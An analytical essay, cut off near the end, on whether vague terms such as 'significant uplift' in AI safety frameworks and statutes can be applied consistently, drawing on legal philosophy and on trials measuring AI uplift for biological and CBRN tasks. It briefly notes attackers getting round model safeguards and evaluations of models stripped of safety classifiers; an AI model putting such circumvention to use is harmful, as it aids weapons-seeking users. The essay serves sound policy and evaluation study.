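# Vague Qualitative Thresholds in AI Regulation: Can Terms Such as "Significant Uplift" Be Applied Consistently?

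## Where AI rules depend on judgement rather than measurement

Legislators and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have both written rules that give developers new duties once an AI system becomes dangerous enough. When a system crosses the threshold set by such a rule, its developer must run more tests, strengthen its safeguards or hold the system back. Some thresholds are numbers. Others are qualitative thresholds, which use words of degree such as "significant", "substantial" or "material", so somebody has to judge whether a given system has crossed them.

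Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a typical rule that depends on judgement. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, singles out AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. The company commits to maintaining protections for these systems, including security controls and programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

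Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 20% complete it when they also have the model. One evaluator concludes that the model helps significantly because it doubled the success rate. Another concludes that it does not, because 80% of novices still failed and the procedure is only one of many steps towards a weapon. Both have read the same results, and neither has misunderstood the word "significantly". If competent evaluators can disagree like this, whether the duty applies depends partly on who does the evaluation.

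AI companies are fairly open about the difficulty of relying on judgement. Anthropic declines to fix in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that this flexibility means one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly states that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out one threshold, for the automation of AI research, had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

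### What a threshold does

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which levels of model ability call for more caution, and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those six also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a threshold as a notion of risk that a developer defines beforehand and that shows when further action is warranted. A company with a finished product and a release date is not well placed to set a threshold, and the Forum warns that without one set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

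At Google and Meta, the judgement determines what the company must do before it releases a model. When a model reaches an early "alert threshold", Google assesses how close it has come to what the company calls a Critical Capability Level, and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached that level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept the risk before any general release. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, two executives assign each model a risk level, which determines the security measures the model must have before the company can consider deploying it.

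A threshold in a statute has the same structure, but is backed by a regulator or a court. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Four kinds of threshold

Some thresholds can be applied without judgement. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which anyone with access to the training records can count. The Forum would use such a threshold only as a first filter, because compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less computation than people once expected, so a compute threshold can miss small models that are dangerous. It can also cover large models that are harmless.

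A risk threshold directly limits the estimated probability and size of a harm, measured in deaths or money. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have crash data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little of either, and the Forum considers reliable estimates impossible for now.

Capability thresholds and outcome-based thresholds fall between these. A capability threshold names something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. An outcome-based threshold names a catastrophe and is judged by how far the model would help someone bring it about. Meta's framework is outcome-based. The company lists catastrophic outcomes, works out "threat scenarios" that could lead to each, and tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any of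 them. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, and the Forum defends them as a compromise, closer to real risk than compute and easier to assess than probability. The compromise has a drawback that the Forum's February brief does not discuss. Numerical thresholds are either a poor guide to danger or based on quantities no one can yet estimate, so developers have settled on kinds of threshold that they usually express with adverbs such as "substantially".

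Adding a number does not necessarily remove the need for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is among the most numerical in these documents. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double the normal rate. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate means a gain of about 81 times in a single year. But the comparison is partly with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to the research, which nobody can observe. It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers noticed that the original could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is different and much easier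 to achieve. It revised the definition again in July, saying that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), reports that in November Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a report dated the previous day, the company had placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the report concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's overall trajectory, and Anthropic's definition allows for expected as well as observed progress. Still, a reader who knew only the figure of 81 could not have predicted either statement.

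### Uplift and the baseline

Most thresholds for weapons turn on uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what the same person could do without it. The tools and information that the person is assumed to have without the model form the baseline. In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = performance with the model − performance with the baseline

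Researchers try to estimate both terms in trials that give the model to one group and withhold it from another. The second term, the baseline, is a problem even before a trial begins because developers have chosen different ones, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) documents. In 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's lower weapons threshold used online resources as they stood in 2023. Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that changes over time. Google now compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's current policy uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for help with novel weapons, but its definition of the threshold for known weapons, quoted earlier, names no baseline.

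In another invented case, novices succeed at a task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 25% of the time with everything freely available today, and 30% of the time with a new model. The model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only 5 over the current one. Two evaluators who agree on what "significant" means could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they use different baselines.

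The Forum sees merit in both a fixed baseline and one that is updated, and left the choice open. A fixed year guards against what it calls a "shifting goalpost". If each model is compared with the tools already in circulation and is only slightly more helpful, every release looks harmless even as the absolute danger grows. But a baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 no longer reflects what would-be attackers can already use, so it becomes less useful for judging the difference a developer's own release would make.

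### The words now in use

Statutes add their own terms to those the companies use. The EU AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to deal with "catastrophic risk", and Colorado's SB 26-189 regulates automated systems that play a part in important decisions about people. The wording below for OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon dates from May 2025, when the Forum compiled its members' thresholds for biological risk. Where a company has several levels, only one appears. Words of degree are in bold.

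| Text | Version | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Ability to **significantly** help people with basic technical backgrounds to acquire and deploy chemical or biological weapons with **serious** potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | May 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum | **Meaningful** counterfactual assistance that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats |
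| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, resulting in additional expected harm at **severe** scale |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Deployment could **substantially** contribute to a threat scenario for a catastrophic outcome |
| Microsoft | May 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum | **Meaningful** uplift to an expert with a novel CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) threat, or to a medium-skilled actor with a known one |
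| Amazon | May 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum | **Material** uplift that would enable a non-expert to **reliably** produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| EU AI Act | Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative techniques that **materially** distort behaviour by **appreciably** impairing the ability to make an informed decision, with **significant** harm the result or the reasonably likely result |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | A foreseeable and **material** risk that a model will **materially** contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
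| Colorado SB 26-189 | 2026 | Use of automated technology to **materially** influence a consequential decision |

California's legislators set numerical thresholds for the size of the harm, but not for how much a model must contribute to it. A court could easily count the deaths but would still have to judge how much the model contributed to them.

In its May brief, the Forum reported that all its members' biological thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It said that developers must in practice judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make it harder to set benchmarks that are comparable across organisations. It suggested that the industry might usefully agree on what "significant" means. The admission carries some weight because the Forum speaks for the developers and meant the brief to announce an emerging consensus. "All" is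 a little too strong, though, because the Forum's own appendix quotes Meta's thresholds of the time without any of the three adjectives. Those thresholds depend on whether attackers acquire "sufficient" capabilities or can "consistently" carry out laboratory protocols, terms that require just as much judgement.

Two companies have since moved away from the Forum's adjectives, with mixed results. In 2025, a model met Google's threshold if it could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources, producing a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. The current version drops both phrases and relies on "severe" instead. Google has also added a lower tier for "material risk" of attacks causing harm that is "significant but not severe", so its evaluators now have to distinguish between "material", "significant" and "severe".

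Anthropic went further with novel weapons. In April 2026, the test in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was still whether a model could "significantly help threat actors" to obtain weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May the test has been whether the model can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a small number could mean hundreds. The new test is more precise because an evaluator can picture the specialist and ask whether the model does that person's job, but how well the model must do it to count as a substitute is still a matter of degree.

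### Who decides, and what consistency would mean

Under a safety framework, the developer writes the terms, applies them and can revise them. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Outside evaluators have a smaller role. Meta consults external experts where it thinks this appropriate, and Anthropic aims to submit its risk reports to independent reviewers, though in the longer run it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Under a statute, the developer usually makes the first assessment too, but a regulator may reject it, and if the dispute goes far enough, a judge will decide what "materially" means.

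Because so many people apply these terms, consistency can fail in several ways. Raters may be inconsistent with each other, as in the example of the novices, where two evaluators read the same test results under the same policy and disagree. A single evaluator may also become inconsistent over time. Someone who found a model's help with laboratory work significant in 2024 may find the same help unremarkable in 2026, having grown used to better models, even though the policy has not changed. Consistency between organisations is harder still, because each works from its own text. OpenAI's and Amazon's staff could each apply their own policy consistently and still classify the same model differently, because OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021 and Amazon with whatever is public today. Even evaluators who all agree can be wrong, for example about what a laboratory test shows about real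 attackers. That is a problem of validity, and greater consistency would not fix it.

One developer's interpretation of a threshold can also affect what other developers decide. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other companies' public models are similarly capable and less well protected, reasoning that its own release would then add little danger. Anthropic has promised, in certain circumstances, to match its competitors' safety measures as far as it can judge them. So if one developer sets a high bar for "significant" and releases a capable model with few safeguards, others may have grounds under their own policies to relax their safeguards too.

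## What makes a threshold vague, and why drafters choose vague words

People call a rule vague for four reasons, which need different fixes. A word may refer to a scale with no clear cutoff, or combine several scales with no rule for weighing them. It may have two separate meanings. Or the drafter may have left out a detail needed to apply the rule. All four problems occur in Anthropic's test of whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons.

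### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

The best-known puzzle about vague words concerns heaps of sand. If some number of grains does not make a heap, one more grain hardly seems to matter, and yet there are heaps. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, dates the puzzle to the fourth century BC and derives its name, the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott runs the argument on a car tyre that loses its tread one molecule at a time and so, apparently, never goes bald. It works just as well on uplift:

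1. A model that raises novices' success rate by zero percentage points does not help them significantly.
2. If a given uplift is not significant, adding a tenth of a percentage point does not make it significant.
3. So an uplift of 0.1 points is not significant.
4. By premise 2 again, an uplift of 0.2 points is not significant either.
5. After 1,000 such steps, a model that takes novices from certain failure to certain success does not help them significantly.

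The conclusion is absurd, although premise 1 is true and premise 2 looks harmless. The argument also works in reverse. An uplift of 100 points is plainly significant, so if subtracting a tenth of a point never makes a significant uplift insignificant, then even a model that provides no uplift provides significant uplift.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. On the epistemic view, premise 2 is false, because there is an exact point at which uplift becomes significant, though nobody knows where it is. Others hold that no such point exists, and that for a range of cases nothing makes it true or false that the uplift is significant. The dispute has limited bearing on consistency, because on either view evaluators have no boundary they can find. If a trial puts the uplift at 10 points, they could run a larger one to learn whether the real figure is nearer 8 or 12. The larger trial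 would not settle whether 10 points is enough to be significant, which only someone with the authority to draw a line can decide.

### Rival scales, double meanings and missing details

Help has more than one dimension, so a cut-off on a single scale would not be enough. Suppose one model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% but the work still takes a year, while another raises it only to 7% but cuts the work to two months. Two evaluators could agree on exact cut-offs for success and time and still disagree about which model helps more, because they weigh speed against success differently. "Basic technical backgrounds" raises the same difficulty. A biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory knows more theory but has less practical skill than a brewer who has spent ten years keeping cultures sterile, and the phrase gives no way to rank them.

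Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, rather than one meaning with borderline cases. Scientists call a result significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, while most people use the word to mean important. Suppose that 2 of 20 novices succeed in a trial with the internet alone, and 6 of 20 succeed with a model as well. The success rate has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual test, since chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a fifth of the time. A trial with many thousands of participants could find a statistically significant uplift of half a percentage point that nobody would worry about. "Create and deploy" is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that helps someone make a weapon but not release it.

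A missing detail causes trouble even when every word is clear. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) recalls telling a benefits officer, while signing up for insurance at work, that his two children were both over 21. The officer called this too vague, because children could sometimes qualify until they were 26. "Over 21" left out what the officer needed to know, but Soames could supply it because his children had definite ages. If a policy names no baseline for uplift, the missing detail is harder to supply, because no fact about the model determines which baseline to use.

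More evidence would help with some parts of Anthropic's phrase, though every part also contains something that evidence cannot decide.

| Part of the phrase | What more data could settle | What only a decision could settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Significantly" | How large the uplift is, and how certain the estimate | How much is enough, and whether statistical significance matters |
| "Help" | The model's effect on success, time and cost | How to weigh these effects, and which baseline to use |
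| "Basic technical backgrounds" | How well people with different training perform | Which mixtures of training and experience count as basic |
| "Create and deploy" | Which stages of the work the model makes easier | Whether help with one stage suffices |
| "Weapons" | How many people an attack with a given agent might kill | How many deaths bring a weapon within the policy |

Evaluators can easily present an answer from the right-hand column as if it came from the middle one. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski warns of this problem in AI law generally. She writes that risk regulation can "cloak what are really policy decisions as technical decisions". By risk regulation, she means law that has organisations assess and reduce the risks of a technology they expect to use. If a company reports that its tests found no significant uplift, readers will probably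 take the whole statement as a test result, but the tests produced only a number, which someone at the company judged insignificant.

### Hart, Endicott and Waldron on vague law

Legal philosophers have argued over vague words for decades, mostly to understand what judges do when they apply them. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart asked what a rule against vehicles in a park forbids. It certainly forbids cars, which belong to the word's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what he called the penumbra, where the word's meaning does not settle whether the rule applies and someone has to decide.

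*Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, shows that the penumbra causes problems in real courts too. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage whatever they carry. Nobody disputed the facts, and measuring the coop would not have settled the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the disagreement as a clash between two respectable principles, that statutes should be read in light of their purpose and that criminal prohibitions should be clear. If the law did not rank those principles, either verdict would have been lawful.

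Hart thought that judges have this kind of freedom in at least some borderline cases. Ronald Dworkin, his most prominent critic, thought there is virtually always a right answer, which a judge has to work out from the principles behind the law. If two regulators read the same test results and only one finds that a model helps significantly, Dworkin's view implies that at least one of them has almost certainly made a mistake, while Hart's allows that both may have acted properly. The complaint on Hart's view would have to be that the outcomes of like cases should not depend on who decides them.

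In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called the general problem open texture. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had coined the term in 1945 for the possibility that even a well-defined word may not settle a case nobody foresaw. In one of his examples, a creature that everybody has taken for a cat grows to a gigantic size. Hart added that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they have not decided what to do about an unexpected one until it arises. The same is true of people who draft AI policies. A drafter who writes "help individuals" probably has in mind someone who asks a chatbot questions and then does the work. If an AI agent orders the materials and directs a contract laboratory by itself, the person has contributed little more than a request, and it is unclear whether "help" still applies.

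Technical terms can also be vague. *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024) examines a recent case in which the trial and appeal judges adopted contrasting notions of an algorithm.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law and, more tentatively, that the uncertainty it causes is not marginal. In a later example, he notes that legislators can set a speed limit or a minimum tread depth, but people drive badly in more ways than anyone could measure or list, so legislators also prohibit careless driving. Dworkin denied that abstract terms of this sort are vague. In his view, they require the judge to construct a theory of what drivers owe each other, and that theory will settle where the line falls in each case. Endicott replies that even the best theory of careless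 driving will not distinguish between two tyres that differ by one molecule. His reply seems right, and it applies equally to "significantly", since no theory of catastrophic risk will identify the tenth of a percentage point at which help begins to matter. Still, Endicott's claim is about legal systems as a whole, and a particular threshold, such as a speed limit, can be precise.

Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, separates the problems of meaning that American lawyers associate with "void for vagueness", the doctrine under which courts strike down laws that give people no fair notice. Among other distinctions, he separates vague terms, where people are unsure at what point on a scale the word stops applying, from contestable terms such as "cruel", where they disagree about what makes something cruel and each side wants the law to adopt its view.

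One way to tell whether a threshold is merely vague or also contestable is to imagine somebody proposing a number. If the word is merely vague, most people should accept any sensible figure, as drivers accept that a speed limit could have been slightly higher. If it is contestable, people will argue about the figure instead. "Significantly help" looks partly contestable. A biosecurity official may count any real reduction in the difficulty of making a weapon as significant. A scientist who uses the same model to teach virology may want to reserve the word for decisive help, and a bigger trial would not settle their disagreement.

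### Agreeing that a word is open

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, tested whether people can at least agree on which legal words leave room for interpretation. They wanted to know how much of the law a computer could apply automatically, and they used "open-textured" broadly, to cover vagueness, ambiguity, missing detail and contested concepts. The study had 26 participants. In its main test, 20 law students worked in ten pairs. Each student read roughly 5,000 words from four European legal texts, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights, and listed every word that seemed open-textured. Four questions guided them, such as whether a word has a broad range of meanings or carries a value judgement.

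Working alone, partners agreed poorly. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.24. Each student then saw the words that only the partner had listed and chose which to adopt, and the average rose to 0.70. The paper's abstract gives the second figure, but it measures agreement after a strong hint, since accepting a colleague's suggestion is easier than finding the same word unaided. The researchers checked for careless acceptance and found that students gave much the same mix of reasons in both rounds, which makes random ticking unlikely but does not rule out that students deferred to their partners.

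About 66% of the clauses in the four texts contained at least one word from the final list, which includes "significant", "substantially" and "serious". This gives some support to Endicott's view that vagueness is not marginal, although a clause that contains an open word can still be easy to apply in most cases.

The students also rated how open each word was, from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners who had both listed a word differed by 1.26 points on average. Two people choosing ratings uniformly at random would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the students agreed only modestly on how open a word was, though Guitton and colleagues consider the 1.26-point difference small.

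Nobody in the study had to apply these words to a case. Two students could both mark "significantly" as open and then disagree about whether a doubled success rate is significant. Students could also give the same verdict on every model without agreeing that the word is open. A kappa of 0.70 for spotting such words is therefore no evidence that evaluators would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

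### When to fix the content of a rule

Drafters often know that a word is vague and choose it anyway. Guitton and colleagues mention several reasons from earlier research. A vague text takes less effort to write. Politicians who disagree can vote for the same words and leave the argument to the courts. Vague words also cover situations that are too varied to list, or that nobody has imagined yet.

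*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual analysis of when vague wording is worthwhile. It distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while the judge or official who hears the case decides the content of a standard afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a judge will say, and the judge has to do the investigating that the drafter skipped. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues describe this burden in an editorial on the EU AI Act, under which organisations have to plan for compliance while they are still uncertain what the law requires.

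The drafter of a rule pays for the investigation once, while the extra cost of a standard comes round with every case. So the choice depends heavily on frequency, and a rule is cheaper when

number of cases × extra cost per case under a standard > extra cost of writing the rule

If a precise rule costs $3 million more to write than a vague standard, for example, and saves $150,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 20 cases. These cases include every decision people make with the law in mind, few of which reach a court. This is why there are speed limits for driving, which is common, whereas courts judge freak accidents by whether somebody took reasonable care. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

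Kaplow (2012) emphasises in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how precise a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. A lawmaker can set a crude rule in advance, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. A judge could decide after the event that "significant" means an uplift of 15 percentage points over the tools of 2023, which would be precise but too late to guide the developer in the case.

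### Few cases, high stakes and fast change

The small number of frontier models favours standards, but judging one model's uplift from scratch can take months of expert work, which favours rules. The balance also depends on how many developers share a rule. If the twelve developers with published safety frameworks each assess two models a year, they produce 24 cases between them. On the invented figures above, a common definition of significant uplift would save more work than it took to write within a year, while a definition that one developer wrote only for itself would take ten years to do so. Kaplow's argument therefore supports a single definition from an industry body or a regulator more strongly than twelve private ones. This may partly explain why individual companies have so often settled for vague terms.

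Rapid change weakens the case for rules, because the work of writing a rule is justified only by the cases it decides before it goes out of date. If AI agents make a definition obsolete after six months, it would decide only 12 cases, even with twelve developers sharing it. The drafter also knows least at the start and has to redo the analysis with every revision, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research.

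High stakes, however, are a reason to fix a threshold's meaning in advance. Waiting until after the event works tolerably for car accidents, because the injured driver can collect damages and other drivers learn from the judgment. After an attack that kills thousands, no developer could pay for the harm, and a court's finding that the model had helped significantly would come too late to prevent the attack. But if a shared rule sets the bar too high, every developer can release a dangerous model while complying with it. Under a loose standard, by contrast, separate evaluators will disagree, and some may be cautious enough to object.

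Safety frameworks are meant to avoid the dilemma by having the decision made after the model exists but before its release, when evaluators have real test results and no harm has yet occurred. Standards as Kaplow describes them, however, are applied by a judge or official who is separate from the person whose conduct is in question. Under a safety framework, the developer usually fills both roles, and it decides what "significant" means when it already knows the test results and what a delay would cost. In the courts, precedent gradually makes vague words more definite, because later judges have to take account of earlier decisions. A developer's private judgement binds nobody else, and competitors can learn from it only if the developer publishes its reasons.

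Drafters can settle some parts of a threshold earlier than others. The baseline, the time allowed for a task and the stages of weapon-making that count are choices that a drafter could set out in a few sentences before any test begins, even if they need revising later. It is harder to decide early how much uplift is too much, because a sensible answer depends on what drafters can learn from the tests about real attackers.

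## Significant uplift: what must be fixed before it can be measured

Testing a model for significant uplift requires six decisions that the phrase leaves open: who the user is, what that person would use instead of the model, which task they attempt, what counts as doing it well, how large a gain matters, and how strong the statistical evidence must be. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should settle a threshold while designing the test, so that experts who later see the results can easily agree on whether the model has crossed it. Disagreement over definitions also does less harm at that stage, because nobody yet knows which definition would let the model pass.

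Two studies made these decisions very differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices do laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts write better attack plans, as graded by experts. Amazon ran the second study with an outside partner, Nemesys Insights.

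| Decision | Hong and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | People with some college-level study of the field but no degree in it (no minimum for nuclear) |
| Baseline | The internet, with AI tools blocked | The internet, through a traditional search engine |
| Task | Laboratory work in 39 four-hour sessions | A written plan, produced in six hours |
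| Outcome | Completion of three core tasks | Expert ratings of the plan |
| Gain that matters | None set | At least 10% of the rating scale |
| Statistical rule | One-sided test at the 5% level | 5% level, corrected for the number of comparisons, in two separate tests |

### The user and the baseline

In the biological part of the Amazon study, participants needed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a similar subject, but a biology degree disqualified them. A new biology graduate would be excluded from Amazon's trial, although Anthropic's policy treats a science degree as a basic technical background.

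Gupta and colleagues set the minimum because people with no training could not act on a model's guidance. They set the maximum partly because experts can already do much of the work, and they say this would inflate the measured uplift. That reason is doubtful, since a control group would contain equally skilled people, so skill would raise the average in both groups. Experts are more likely to shrink the measured effect, because they have less room to improve. The paper's other reason is better. Most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat.

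Users also differ in how well they get help from a model. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants a four-hour course on using language models, but some of those with access to the models barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image to one. The researchers accept that more proficient novices might have done better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying such conditions in advance and varying them where possible. These conditions include training, supporting software, and how much computation the model may use on each answer.

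Testing a group, even a well-trained one, measures only average uplift, but the policies are meant to catch dangerous individuals. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of success without a model, and the model doubles this chance for the most determined tenth of users but leaves it unchanged for the rest. The average rises only from 10% to 11%. An evaluator who looks at the average will probably see no significant uplift, although the people most likely to attempt an attack have become twice as likely to succeed.

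Evaluators must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers often test versions that refuse fewer requests, because a motivated attacker may get round the safeguards on the public version (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). Hong and colleagues likewise tested models without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. A trial of the protected versions could have found less uplift, but it would have measured the safeguards together with the model's ability.

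A baseline is hard to reproduce even when a policy names one. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's former 2023 baseline both refer to the internet as it was in those years, but a participant who searches the web today will find pages written since then. Hong and colleagues came closest to Google's baseline, a world without generative AI. They blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages for the control group, whose members could read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. They also blocked email and messaging for both groups, so participants couldn't ask a knowledgeable friend for help. A real novice could, which might reduce the advantage of using the model.

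Amazon's policy compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools". By 2026 those tools included many capable chatbots, but Gupta and colleagues took the phrase to mean resources such as web searches, published literature and community forums. Meta's framework includes existing AI in the baseline, according to their paper's comparison of company policies. If Amazon's control group had been able to use a competitor's chatbot, it would probably have written better plans, and the measured uplift would have been smaller. The narrower baseline was therefore the more cautious choice, although it is not the most natural reading of Amazon's words.

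### The task and the outcome

Researchers cannot let participants build a weapon, so they have to test similar but safer work. Hong and colleagues used laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project. Gupta and colleagues asked for plans that nobody would carry out. They call this their study's most fundamental limitation because the graders could only estimate whether a plan would work.

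The omissions affect measured uplift in ways that are hard to predict. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a rigorous trial removes obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting access to a laboratory. Participants may therefore succeed more often than attackers would. But the trial will understate the uplift from a model that is especially good at helping people past the missing obstacles, and may overstate it if the model is no help with them.

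The time allowed varies even more than the tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in 2025 assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours, and most of those in the Amazon study had six hours. A model that saves a novice three weeks of reading might make a large difference in a short study but very little difference over a year.

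Evaluators also have to decide whether help with only part of the work counts as significant uplift. Suppose an undertaking has five stages, a novice has a 20% chance of completing each, and a model raises the chance at one stage to 40%. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.032% to 0.064%. The model has doubled both chances, but it has added 20 percentage points at one stage and almost nothing to the chance of completing all five. Under Amazon's rule, a large enough gain at any single stage can count as material uplift. Graders rated each stage as though all the earlier ones had succeeded, so a very poor early stage did not lower the marks for a good later one.

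Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a safe task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. Researchers would score tasks on traits such as complexity, required expertise and materials, calculate how similar two tasks are, and then test whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in one passage that the substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on the dangerous task, but in their detailed protocol they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A larger problem is that researchers can confirm a prediction about a dangerous task only by measuring people's performance on it, which the substitute was meant to avoid. They can test the method on pairs of safe tasks, but they would have to assume that it also works for dangerous ones.

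The choice of outcome can reverse the apparent result. In a written test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI help averaged 28%, while leading experts without it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The Forum says developers may use expert performance as a threshold and treat a model as low-risk while novices who use it remain well below that level. Novices with AI help passed that threshold on the written test, but in Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, novices with AI help completed the core work no more often than novices without it.

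Recent models that took the written test alone scored between 55% and 61%, about twice the score of novices with AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well as people with and without it, which helps show whether people are working with the model or only passing on its answers. If the model alone outperforms people who use it, they may not be using it well, and a better interface or more practice could increase uplift without any change to the model.

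Some researchers hope to make trials more comparable. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes shared libraries of tasks as one emerging solution. If two developers used the same tasks, they could at least tell whether they disagreed about their models or about what "significant" means.

### A doubling or five percentage points

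Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with only the internet, and 10% complete it when they also have a model:

ratio = 10% ÷ 5% = 2

difference = 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points

This model crosses the threshold if significant uplift means making success at least twice as likely, but falls far short if it means a gain of at least 25 percentage points. Conversely, a model that raises the success rate from 60% to 85% meets the 25-point threshold but makes success only 1.4 times as likely.

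Neither rule suits every purpose. The number of additional successes depends on the difference between the two success rates. Among 1,000 people who try, doubling the rate from 5% to 10% means 50 more successes, while doubling it from 0.1% to 0.2% means one more. Neither increase would meet a 25-point threshold, yet 50 additional successes could be intolerable if each might kill thousands of people.

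Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

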